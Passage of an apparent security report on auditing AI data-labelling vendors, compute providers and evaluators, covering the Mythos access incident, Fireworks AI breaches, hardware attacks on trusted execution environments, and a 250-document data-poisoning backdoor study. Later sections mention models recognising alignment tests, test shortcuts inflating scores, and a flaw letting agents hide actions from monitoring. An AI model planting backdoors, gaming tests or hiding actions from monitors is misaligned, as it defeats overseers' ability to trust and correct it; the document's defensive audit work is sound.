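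Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a group of unauthorized users had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays Bloomberg's report, someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped the group. Its members then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models.

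They reportedly learned the pattern from the data stolen at Mercor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* both report this, but both rely on Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms it. If this is true, the breach of one vendor helped outsiders misuse another vendor's access within weeks, through a detail that few companies would treat as secret.

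Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. It didn't name the vendor, so it is unclear whether this was a labelling firm. None of these accounts reports theft of weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes people using the model, not copying it, although the headline has the word "leaked". SC Media reported that the group also tested other unreleased Anthropic models.

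Guessing a restricted model's address shouldn't be enough to use it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes Shane Fry, a security executive at RunSafe, as saying the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, the system probably checked that the account was valid but not which models it was allowed to use. Making names harder to guess would be a poor fix, because many people at a vendor have to know them. Hurel and colleagues include the model's name in AL1, the lowest level of evaluator access, which is reasonable as long as the server refuses anyone without permission.

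Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided attention by asking Mythos only for simple things such as websites. An alarm triggered by dangerous prompts wouldn't have gone off. A daily check of the accounts using each model against the accounts approved for it would have been much more likely to catch them.

### Open documents at Scale AI and Surge AI

Two other labelling firms exposed documents in 2025 without any break-in. Business Insider reported in June that one of them, Scale AI, had kept instructions for projects with Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Scale switched off public sharing and said it would investigate.

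Business Insider reported in July that Surge AI, an Anthropic contractor, had left its website guidance open to the public. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the document. A developer that lists only the instructions it sent will therefore miss those the vendor wrote.

### The audit programme

The auditor can test each of the main controls directly, using test accounts and harmless documents.

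| Control | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Call 20 randomly chosen raters by video without warning, and ask about a recent task; compare payment details for all raters | Someone else answers, or several raters share a bank account |
| Devices | Open the rating tool on an unregistered computer, then try to download the instructions | The tool opens, or the download works |
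| Accounts per project | Log in as a rater on one project and enter the web address of another project's tasks | The tasks appear, or several people share the login |
| Separation of clients | Search all the vendor's documents for distinctive sentences from the developer's instructions | A match turns up in another customer's folder |
| Document sharing | Open every link to the project's documents in a browser that isn't signed in | Any document opens |
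| Software dependencies | Name a known malicious package and ask for every machine that installed it | The vendor can't answer the same day |
| Removal of leavers | Compare active accounts with the past 30 days' payments | An account is active but its owner has done no paid work |
| Model endpoints | Using a test account, change the model's name in a request to that of a dummy model the account may not use | The dummy model replies, or nobody receives an alarm |

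The video calls are a weak test by themselves. If 5% of raters were impostors, 20 calls would have only a 64% chance of reaching at least one, by the sampling formula given earlier. The payment comparison covers every rater, and a script can run it in a few minutes. Some shared payment accounts will have innocent explanations, such as a married couple who both work as raters, so the auditor should ask before reporting fraud.

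It is harder to test whether a labelling firm keeps its clients separate, because these firms often work for direct competitors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has built training data for "every frontier lab", and NDTV reports that it has more than 100 customers. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell about $500 million of data to Chinese AI developers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

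A vendor may properly sell to competing developers, but a manager who has written a good rubric for one customer may reuse it for the next without thinking of it as theft. The developer can't search its rivals' folders at the vendor, so an outside auditor has to search them for the developer's text and report only whether there was a match. The developer can make copied text easier to find by putting a few unusual but harmless phrases in its instructions, such as an invented name in an example. The auditor should also list the managers who work on two competing projects at once, because a text search won't find a rubric that someone has rewritten from memory.

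The poisoned LiteLLM versions are a good example for the dependency test. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) is a public record of the malicious package that the vendor's security software can match automatically. The auditor should ask about packages that other software installed, because LiteLLM warned that some victims received the malicious package as part of another tool. Companies that had pinned their software to an earlier version, so that their servers would install only that version, weren't affected. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates. If the vendor finds a machine that ran the malicious code, it should show that it replaced every password and key on that machine, because deleting the package isn't enough.

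Auditors should check often whether people who have left a labelling project still have access, because a project can end without warning and several hundred people may lose their reason for access at once. Payment records help show who has left, and the labelling firm has its own motive to keep them accurate. A rater who has moved to another customer's project will still be getting paid, so the auditor should check payments for each project separately.

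The endpoint test may reveal a fault on the developer's side, since the developer often runs the server that accepts or refuses the request. In that case, the developer should fix the server immediately, without waiting for the vendor to tighten its account controls.

### Poisoned labels

A dishonest rater can also damage a model through the work they submit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

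The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random words. They wanted the model to behave normally until a user typed the phrase, then produce gibberish. A hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. This contradicted the common assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data.

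The number 250 isn't a general threshold. Producing gibberish is simple and does little harm, and the researchers left open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Their main experiments also dealt with the first stage of training, while labellers mostly supply data for later stages. The paper reports a similar pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, so the risk from labellers is plausible, but the results don't show that 250 bad ratings would corrupt a frontier model.

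The result still matters for quality control because random checks can easily miss a small number of poisoned items. Suppose a labelling firm delivers a million items, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random. By the same sampling formula, the chance of finding at least one poisoned item is 1 − 0.99975^1000, or about 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 12,000 checks, which would find only three poisoned items on average and leave the other 247 in the data.

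Tracing data to the people who supplied it works better than checking items at random. Suppose that 4,000 raters contributed 250 items each, and that all of one rater's items are bad and everyone else's are good. Checking one item from each rater is certain to find a bad one, while checking 4,000 items at random would find one only about 63% of the time. A careful attacker would mix bad items with good work, so the reviewer should check several items from each rater. If the reviewer finds a bad item, the firm can set aside everything from that account, provided it has recorded who wrote and approved each item.

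Software can also search all million items. A simple trigger has to recur, so a rare phrase that appears in a few hundred items from a handful of accounts is worth checking. This search won't find a trigger made of common words, or one that depends on a subject instead of a phrase. Limiting how much each person can contribute gives some protection against those triggers, but only if the identity checks work, because an impostor with 50 accounts can submit five bad items from each.

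The auditor can test these controls by submitting harmless marked items through an ordinary rater's account, with the developer's agreement, and checking whether the firm catches them before delivery. The developer then removes any that got through. The auditor should also try to change an item after a reviewer has approved it. If the change reaches the delivered file without a warning, the firm's reviews don't protect the data the developer receives.

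### Monitoring workers

The easiest way to catch a rater who copies instructions or lends out their account is to record what happens on their computer. Monitoring software can take screenshots, record activity and check the user's face through the camera. Remote workers may be in another country, and the firm may never meet them, so it needs some evidence of who is doing the work.

The lawsuits against Mercor illustrate the risk to workers. According to PYMNTS, plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, and that Mercor shared monitoring data with its customers. Mercor disputes the claims, which remain unproven. Workers can't change their faces after a leak as they could a password, and a screenshot of a personal computer may include medical messages or a bank balance.

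Screenshots can weaken the developer's security too. A screenshot taken while a rater reads the grading instructions is another copy of them, and an archive of screenshots may contain material from every project the firm runs. The software also can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

For most projects, monitoring the workspace makes more sense than monitoring the rater's computer. Raters can work in a locked-down remote desktop or browser where the firm logs which documents they open, what they try to download and when they sign in. The firm can check faces at recruitment and occasionally afterwards, keeping the result and deleting the image. The developer needs the alerts and account numbers, but rarely the names. Full screen recording may be justified for a few very sensitive projects, if the firm supplies the computers and tells the workers beforehand. Splitting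 the instructions among raters would reduce the need for such recording.

An auditor should treat the monitoring records as another store of sensitive data, which data protection law may also cover. To see what the firm collects, the auditor can install its monitoring software on a spare computer, open a made-up bank page during a paid session and again after signing out, and then ask for everything the firm recorded. If the records include the visit made after signing out, the firm is watching people in their own time and should stop immediately. The auditor should also ask who has opened the archive in the past month, since a supervisor who can browse the screenshots can read the instructions for projects they don't work on.

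## Auditing compute providers

A compute provider has to hold a model's weights to run it, whereas a labelling firm can work without them. The auditor therefore traces the weights file through the provider's equipment and identifies who could read it at each point.

### Four kinds of provider

Large cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, write the software that isolates customers from one another and employ big security teams. A developer can rarely inspect much of the provider's systems itself. The audit should start with the settings the developer controls, because a mistake in its own permissions is more likely than misconduct by a cloud engineer.

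Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, rent out clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Many rent each machine to one customer at a time, so different customers' programs don't run on the same server. But some are young firms that lease their buildings, and the research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes the industry's security in *most neoclouds suck at security*. An auditor should start with the provider's administrator accounts and the network that connects its customers' machines.

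A data-centre landlord houses servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. Its staff cannot log in to the servers but may do small repairs for tenants based in another city, so the audit should start with physical access and the rules for repairs.

A model host runs models for other companies and usually charges by the amount of text processed. The host often rents its machines from a cloud provider, which may lease space from a landlord. The safety of the weights can then depend on all three companies.

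### The path of the weights through a rented cluster

Suppose a developer uploads an encrypted weights file to a provider that will run the model. The table shows who could read the weights at each point.

| Where the weights are | Developer's staff | Provider's administrators | Maintenance contractors | Other tenants | Who controls the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anyone with permission to decrypt | Yes, if they can also use the key | Only encrypted data, from a drive they remove | Only if permissions are wrong | The developer sets permissions; the provider enforces them |
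| Key service | Key managers can unlock the weights | Possibly, if the provider stores the master key | No | No | Whoever stores the master key |
| Network | Those who manage the servers | Yes, if the link is unencrypted | Yes, by tapping an unencrypted cable | Only if separation fails | The provider, unless the developer encrypts the traffic |
| Processor memory | Those who can log in as administrator | Usually, without a trusted execution environment | With special equipment | Only through a flaw | The provider; partly the chip maker if there is a trusted execution environment |
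| Backup | Anyone who can restore and decrypt it | Yes, if it is readable or they can use the key | Only if it is readable | Only if permissions are wrong | Whoever runs the backups |
| Retired disks | Normally not | Until someone erases the disk | Yes, if the disk is readable | The next user, if erasure fails | The provider |

Servers often keep a copy of the model weights on their own fast disks so that they can restart quickly. These local copies are easy to forget, and the encryption settings on the shared storage may not apply to them. The auditor should log in to a running server and search its disks for copies.

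Auditors need to check what a provider means by "customer-managed key" in its brochure. Usually, the developer sets the rules for using a key stored in the provider's hardware. The hardware is meant to stop the provider's staff from extracting the key, but the provider still runs the service that decides whether a request meets the rules. The developer can avoid relying on that service by keeping the master key on its own equipment.

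A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so the provider spreads it over several, often in more than one server. In some clusters, the fast links between GPUs are left unencrypted to avoid slowing them down. Anyone who can copy the traffic on those links could collect the weights as they load.

A customer who rents a whole server doesn't share its memory with other customers, but the provider still has access to the machine. A server usually has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the server remotely and update its firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system. Someone who controls the management controller may be able to start the server with different software. The provider runs the network for these controllers, and the customer normally can't see who uses it.

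Disk encryption may not protect backups. If a backup program copies files from a running server whose disk is already unlocked, it may save them in readable form.

Disks fail regularly in a large cluster. A broken disk may not respond to an erase command, but a specialist might still recover data from it, and the provider may return it to the manufacturer under warranty. Encrypting every disk from its first day solves most of this problem. If a broken disk was never encrypted, the provider should shred it on site.

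The developer's own staff appear in almost every row. An attacker with the password of one of the developer's administrators can read the weights through the normal route, and the provider's logs will record this as a customer using its own files.

### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary shared server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines and can read the memory of all of them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The provider's administrators can still start, pause or delete the virtual machine, but if they read its memory through the hypervisor, they get only encrypted data.

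Most of the model's computation runs on GPUs, which need their own protection. Nvidia introduced this protection with its H100 chip, which has a confidential mode that blocks outside attempts to read the GPU's memory and encrypts data passing between the GPU and the main processor. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the chip, so the memory's security depends on how hard it is to open the package without breaking it. If a model spans several GPUs, the auditor should also check whether the links between them are encrypted, because this varies with the hardware generation and settings.

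Encrypted memory is of little use if the developer sends its key to the wrong machine. Remote attestation lets the developer check the machine before sending the key.

1. As the protected virtual machine starts, the processor measures it by computing a hash of the starting software and settings.
2. The developer's checking service sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The processor puts the number, the hash, its firmware version and a public key that the virtual machine has just created into a report, and signs it with a private key held in the hardware. The GPU signs a report of its own.
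3. The service traces both signatures back to the chip makers' certificates and compares the hashes with the developer's approved list. It rejects old firmware, withdrawn certificates and any machine in debugging mode, which would expose its memory.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the software inside that virtual machine can open it and decrypt the weights.

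The auditor should first establish who runs the checking service, who controls the approved list, and who can change the rule that releases the key. If the provider does any of these, an administrator there could approve any machine, so the developer or a firm independent of the provider should do them instead.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produced it. An engineer on the audit team should build the software from its source code on a separate machine and confirm that its hash matches the approved one. The engineer also has to read the code, because software that accepts remote logins or writes crash reports to an ordinary disk can still leak the weights after passing attestation.

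The auditor then uses a dummy key to test whether the check rejects invalid requests. A server requests the key with one setting changed, then with older firmware, then with the GPU's confidential mode switched off, and finally with a report recorded the day before. The service should refuse each request and raise an alarm.

Even when attestation succeeds, it can't show that the approved software has no flaws or that nobody broke into it after it started. It gives no information about copies of the weights on other machines, and it doesn't stop distillation. A standard report also doesn't establish which building the machine is in or who can open its case.

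### Published designs for confidential inference

Running a model inside such an environment is called confidential inference. In 2024, OpenAI called for GPUs that can attest to their own state, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip. Apple announced its Private Cloud Compute system the same year. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software hash appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to examine.

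Apple's design protects users' data from Apple's own administrators. Apple owns the model and the servers, so it doesn't have to protect the weights from a separate host. But a developer could adopt a similar public log, which makes it hard to secretly approve a special version of the software for one server.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the testing firm now called Irregular, published a design in 2025 for protecting both model weights and users' prompts. A small trusted program decrypts the data and passes it only to software with a valid signature. The paper also covers AI chips without a protected mode of their own, which have to rely on the protection around the main processor. Anthropic presented this as early research. A published design isn't evidence that a provider uses it, so an auditor should ask for the attestation reports from the cluster that runs the model.

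### Attacks on the hardware, and the makers' replies

In the autumn of 2025, three research teams showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat these protections by placing a small device between the processor and its memory.

- Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and elsewhere, used a device that cost about $50. It undermined Intel's older SGX protection and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.
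- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the secret key that an SGX machine uses for attestation.
- TEE.fail, from a team at the same two universities and the firm Synkhronix, extended this kind of attack to newer DDR5 servers with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, for less than $1,000. The researchers also used their forged reports to undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Nvidia also pointed to physical controls. This is a fair description of what they sell, but a customer who bought the protection because it didn't trust the provider is still exposed to the provider's technicians, who have access to the machines.

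Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory. The thief can sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the developer's service will send that machine the key to the weights. The service should therefore release the weights key only to individual chips on a list, so that an attestation key stolen from any other server is useless. An attacker then has to open one of the listed machines, and the auditor can check who was able to do that.

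Some attacks don't need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let someone in control of the host interfere with a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD issued patches, but they help only if the provider installs them and the developer's service rejects machines without them.

### The Fireworks AI incidents

Fireworks AI, a model host in California with more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had reached environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Environment variables are settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. Fireworks said at that point that it had no evidence of access to customers' models,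 datasets, training data or inference traffic.

Attackers reached Fireworks a second time through its own supplier, an outside cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. They breached the supplier on 23 October and used that access the next day to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An unnamed source said that tens of thousands of files were involved and that some contained customer data, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

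On 9 November Fireworks published a much broader description of the intrusion. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks' statement that it had found an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The intruder had also reached account and billing information.

David reads "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights. These could be fragments of a weights file or checkpoints from unfinished training, and only the checkpoints are likely to run. An affected customer should ask for the name and size of every file.

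The dates on which customers learned of the theft varied.

| Customer | What happened | When Fireworks told it | When it told its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Attacker read drivers' data on 7 October | 9 October | Notices dated 10 November |
| Notion | Attacker took chat transcripts; date unclear | 2 November; on 6 November, that real customer data might be affected | From 9 November |
| Cursor | Attacker used a key held by Fireworks; tampered software appeared on 29 October | Unclear | 30 October about the software; 13 November about the Fireworks key |

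Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, the day before the attacker read Uber's data. Uber cut its connections with Fireworks as soon as it learned of the breach, so a call on the 6th might have prevented the theft, if Fireworks already knew that Uber was at risk. David writes that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never fired. In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil counts at least 7,870 affected people in three states. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, puts the total at almost 150,000 drivers.

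Notion, which makes workplace software, waited longest to be told. It got the first call 27 days after Fireworks discovered the October misuse and nine days after the second intrusion. Notion still believed then that the attackers had reached only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. It disconnected Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there, but didn't learn until 6 November that real records might have been exposed. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of its workspaces and mostly lacked names, but they contained whatever users had typed, including any passwords.

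The damage spread furthest beyond the original theft at Cursor, a maker of coding software. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area for sharing data. The attacker used it to copy records of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and found working credentials in some of them. With those, the attacker got into Cursor's other tools and eventually obtained a credential for its extension marketplace. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The copy, which tried to install a backdoor on users' machines, stayed up for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 people. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that programming errors would have stopped it from working on many Windows and Mac computers.

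CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, which covers Cursor's first disclosure, doesn't mention Fireworks. Cursor confirmed the connection two weeks later. By mid-November, Fireworks hadn't explained how the attacker first got its credentials, and no public statement had confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

Fireworks AI had advertised itself as fully compliant with SOC 2 Type II and guaranteed "no data retention". That guarantee can't have covered everything, since Notion had files there to delete. According to Fireworks AI's data security page, only a few employees can reach "production systems", and the company logs and reviews their access. At another company, customer data was also on development machines, where a test limited to production would have missed it.

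### Other attacks on hosting platforms

The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame one group. The attackers mainly wanted customers' keys to AI models, which they could use or resell while the victim paid the bill, a practice called LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's researchers saw charges above $100,000 in a single day.

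Wiz traced two stolen keys and found that someone had tested each within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked, before being used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. An alarm for any call from an unfamiliar address could have revealed the theft days before the bill rose. Fireworks also warned customers that deleting a key from its platform doesn't cancel it, so they had to revoke it with the company that issued it.

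On 17 November, an intruder used stolen credentials to create programs inside customers' clusters on Rackspace Spot, a low-cost cloud, and could have read any password or key stored there. Rackspace learned of the breach from a customer a day later, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*. It then decided to close the service and gave customers until 8 December to leave. A developer with weights on such a platform would have had to carry out both its emergency and planned exits within three weeks.

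### The audit programme

These tests use a dummy weights file and test accounts, with the provider's written agreement.

| Control | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | Export every account that controls storage, servers or management controllers; ask an administrator to open the dummy file | The file opens without a second person's approval |
| Key custody | Have the developer refuse the key to one test server, then restart it | The model loads anyway |
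| Egress limits | Compare the configured cap with the amount of dummy data that gets out by each route | More leaves than the settings allow |
| Separation of tenants | Rent a second account and try to reach the first one's storage, network and controllers | Anything answers |
| Firmware | Compare the versions on processors, GPUs, network cards and controllers with the approved list | An old version runs, or nobody has a list |
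| Physical entry | Match a month of door records to repair orders; open several randomly chosen servers | A visit has no order, or a server contains an unknown part |
| Disposal | Choose 20 disks from purchase records and trace each one | A disk is missing |
| Fourth parties | Compare the supplier list with invoices, network connections and remote logins | A supplier isn't on the list |

A quick test is to have the developer refuse the key and check whether a server can still load the model. If it can, there is another copy of the key or a readable copy of the weights, and the auditor should find it before doing anything else.

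Providers tend to show auditors the configured egress limit because it is a single number on a screen. The auditor should record that limit beside the measured result for each route, including exempt routes, and repeat the test after any network change.

Testing separation from a second account is fair only if that account runs on the same kind of equipment as the developer's cluster. Many clouds run customers' programs in packages called containers, and in 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container software that could let one container take over a shared machine. Nvidia fixed the flaw, but a provider that delayed the update would have remained vulnerable even if its documents showed that customers were well separated. A developer that meets SL3 avoids much of this risk because it doesn't share machines with other customers.

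The physical inspection should include the repair process. A contractor with a valid order can spend an hour alone with an open server, which is long enough to install a device. The provider should send two people to each repair, photograph the inside of the server before and after, and require the server to pass attestation again before it gets the key. The photographs are important because a device like the ones in the 2025 research might not change the attestation result.

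The auditor should ask which fourth parties (the provider's own suppliers) could give an attacker access to the developer's materials. Attackers reached the datasets of Fireworks' customers through its cloud supplier, which presumably had no business reason to read them. The audit should therefore cover development and test machines unless the provider can show that they have never held customer data and can't connect to systems that do.

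If a data centre landlord has no login to the servers, the auditor tests only its controls on physical entry, repairs and disposal. The auditor tests the other controls at whichever company manages the machines. If a large cloud provider refuses some of these tests, the developer needs an assurance report on the controls those tests would have covered.

### What a customer can verify alone

| Subject | What the customer can check alone | What only the provider or its auditor can see |
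|---|---|---|
| Keys | Its own log of unlock requests; attestation reports | Copies of a key in the provider's systems |
| Software | Versions visible from its own servers | The hypervisor and management controllers |
| Data leaving | How much it can send out from its own servers | Routes that the provider's staff and backups use |
| People | Its own accounts | Administrators, contractors and their real permissions |
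| Neighbours | Whether it can reach another account it rents | The settings for every tenant |
| Building | What a guided tour shows | Door records, camera footage and repair orders |
| Old disks | That it destroyed its own key | What happened to each disk |

Customers can easily run some checks themselves. SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that compares the software on a rented GPU machine or cluster with versions that have known flaws. The tool covers only what a customer can see, so SemiAnalysis interviews providers and their customers to learn about the rest.

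Customers can also put fake credentials in their prompts and watch for anyone trying to use them. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon cloud keys. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use either, so any attempt showed that someone had read that prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports signs of compromise at at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The researchers also found services that appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings.

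Many of the prompts went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' servers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 services run by those three and other providers. OpenRouter hadn't named the three by 1 December, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

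ENTER.CO also reports the providers' explanations, which an auditor could turn into tests. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential that let an outsider download stored prompts. Novita mistakenly sent some requests to the model maker MiniMax for months, so customers were unknowingly using a fourth party. An attacker broke into a Phala server and took credentials from its virtual machines. Phala sells hosting in trusted execution environments, but it is unclear whether that server used one.

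Bait works less well for weights, because running a stolen model doesn't alert its owner. A developer can put fake cloud keys in the same folder as the weights and set an alarm for their use. This would catch a thief who takes the whole folder and tries the keys, but not one who copies only the weights.

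## Auditing evaluators without weakening their independence

Unlike a compute provider, an evaluator looks for faults in the model, and its findings may delay a release. Auditing the evaluator therefore gives the developer power over an organisation that is supposed to judge it. Suppose an auditor finds test transcripts on a researcher's laptop in the same week that the researcher finds the model can help design a pathogen. If the developer then suspends access, nobody outside can tell whether it did so to protect the transcripts or to obstruct the evaluation.

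The developer can't simply skip the audit, because the tests that find the most faults tend to need the deepest access.

### What deeper access finds

Charnock and colleagues argue for wider access mainly because shallow tests miss dangerous abilities. If one prompt in a million triggers a hidden behaviour, an evaluator who sends 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of finding it. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt make the behaviour more likely, or alter the internal activity directly.

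Seeing the probability of each word also saves evaluators a lot of work. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can multiply them to get the answer's likelihood directly.

Evaluators may interpret a result differently after reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested it wasn't hiding its abilities. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been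 too confident that the model wasn't hiding its abilities.

Better access can also help evaluators correct results that overstate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a security auditor had required METR to delete its transcripts the same day, the evidence for that correction would have been lost.

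The best recent evidence for giving evaluators deep access comes from a pilot review at OpenAI. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With access to internal code and some technical staff, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

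Under the EU code, an evaluator's "appropriate" access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively on their scale of access. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. This is their reading of the code, so a developer that offers only AL1 for a major new model can still argue that it has complied.

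### Why developers hold back

Evaluators often need a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, because refusals hide what the model can do. A dishonest evaluator could use the same model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who test the safety filters also end up with a list of ways around them that would help an attacker.

Evaluators also learn things that a file search won't find. A researcher who works at one developer in March and at its rival in June may unintentionally pass on a training method. CNA reports that developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors.

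Some of the reasons concern staff time and scheduling rather than secrets. Developers' staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A 20-day test may also delay the release, or finish after the developer has changed the model so much that the results no longer apply to what customers will use.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this with safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire, document rooms, escorts, staff screening and a single person who coordinates the visit. They add that companies often undergo outside tests voluntarily, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This last inference is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of queries may think quite differently about opening the model's internals.

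Hurel and colleagues partly blame missing security standards for evaluators' limited access. Developers can't tell which evaluators are secure, so they restrict access, and evaluators then can't do their work properly. A credible audit could help both by giving developers a reason to grant access.

### Four ways to give access

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can test | What can leak | What the auditor must check |
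|---|---|---|---|
| Queries over an API | Answers and written reasoning; sometimes word probabilities or a fine-tuned version | Answers, methods of getting past safeguards, access keys | Accounts, keys, transcripts, and the networks where the model uses tools |
| Work inside the developer's environment | Potentially whatever the developer's own researchers can test | What people see, hear and remember | People, devices, exports and the developer's own permissions |
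| Secure room or trusted execution environment | Internals and documents, using approved programs | Whatever the approved results reveal | The room or attestation, and the rule for releasing results |
| Copy of the weights | Anything, for as long as the copy exists | The whole model | Everything in the audit of a host |

The arrangements also differ in how much of the testing the developer sees. With an API, every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so the developer may learn of a bad result before the evaluator has written it up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has given some evaluators "zero-data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts and answers. That protects the evaluator's independence but removes the developer's best record of distillation. As a compromise, the developer can keep only counts, such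 as the number of queries and words per account.

An evaluator that works on the developer's laptops has very little privacy, because the developer can record the screen. The developer's security team has a legitimate reason to do so, but the contract should require that team to keep the recordings to itself and not share them with the people who built the model.

A trusted execution environment can hide each side's secrets from the other. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads encrypted test questions, and the approved software releases only the scores. The developer can't train the next model on the questions because it never sees them. But Charnock and colleagues point out that such systems need to become more efficient and easier to run, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. These systems also don't suit open-ended work,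 where a researcher looks at one result before deciding what to try next.

A secure room suits that kind of work better. The researcher can explore freely on a machine with no outside connection, and someone checks the notes and results before they leave. That person shouldn't be able to hold back a result because it is embarrassing, so the release rule should list the permitted reasons for refusal.

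Giving the evaluator a copy of the model allows the most freedom but leaves the developer with the least protection. The LLaMA leak of 2023 showed that approving each recipient does little if there are many of them. If 100 research groups each have a 1% chance of leaking a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. The developer can make a different tiny, harmless change to each copy to trace a leak, but it can't undo the leak.

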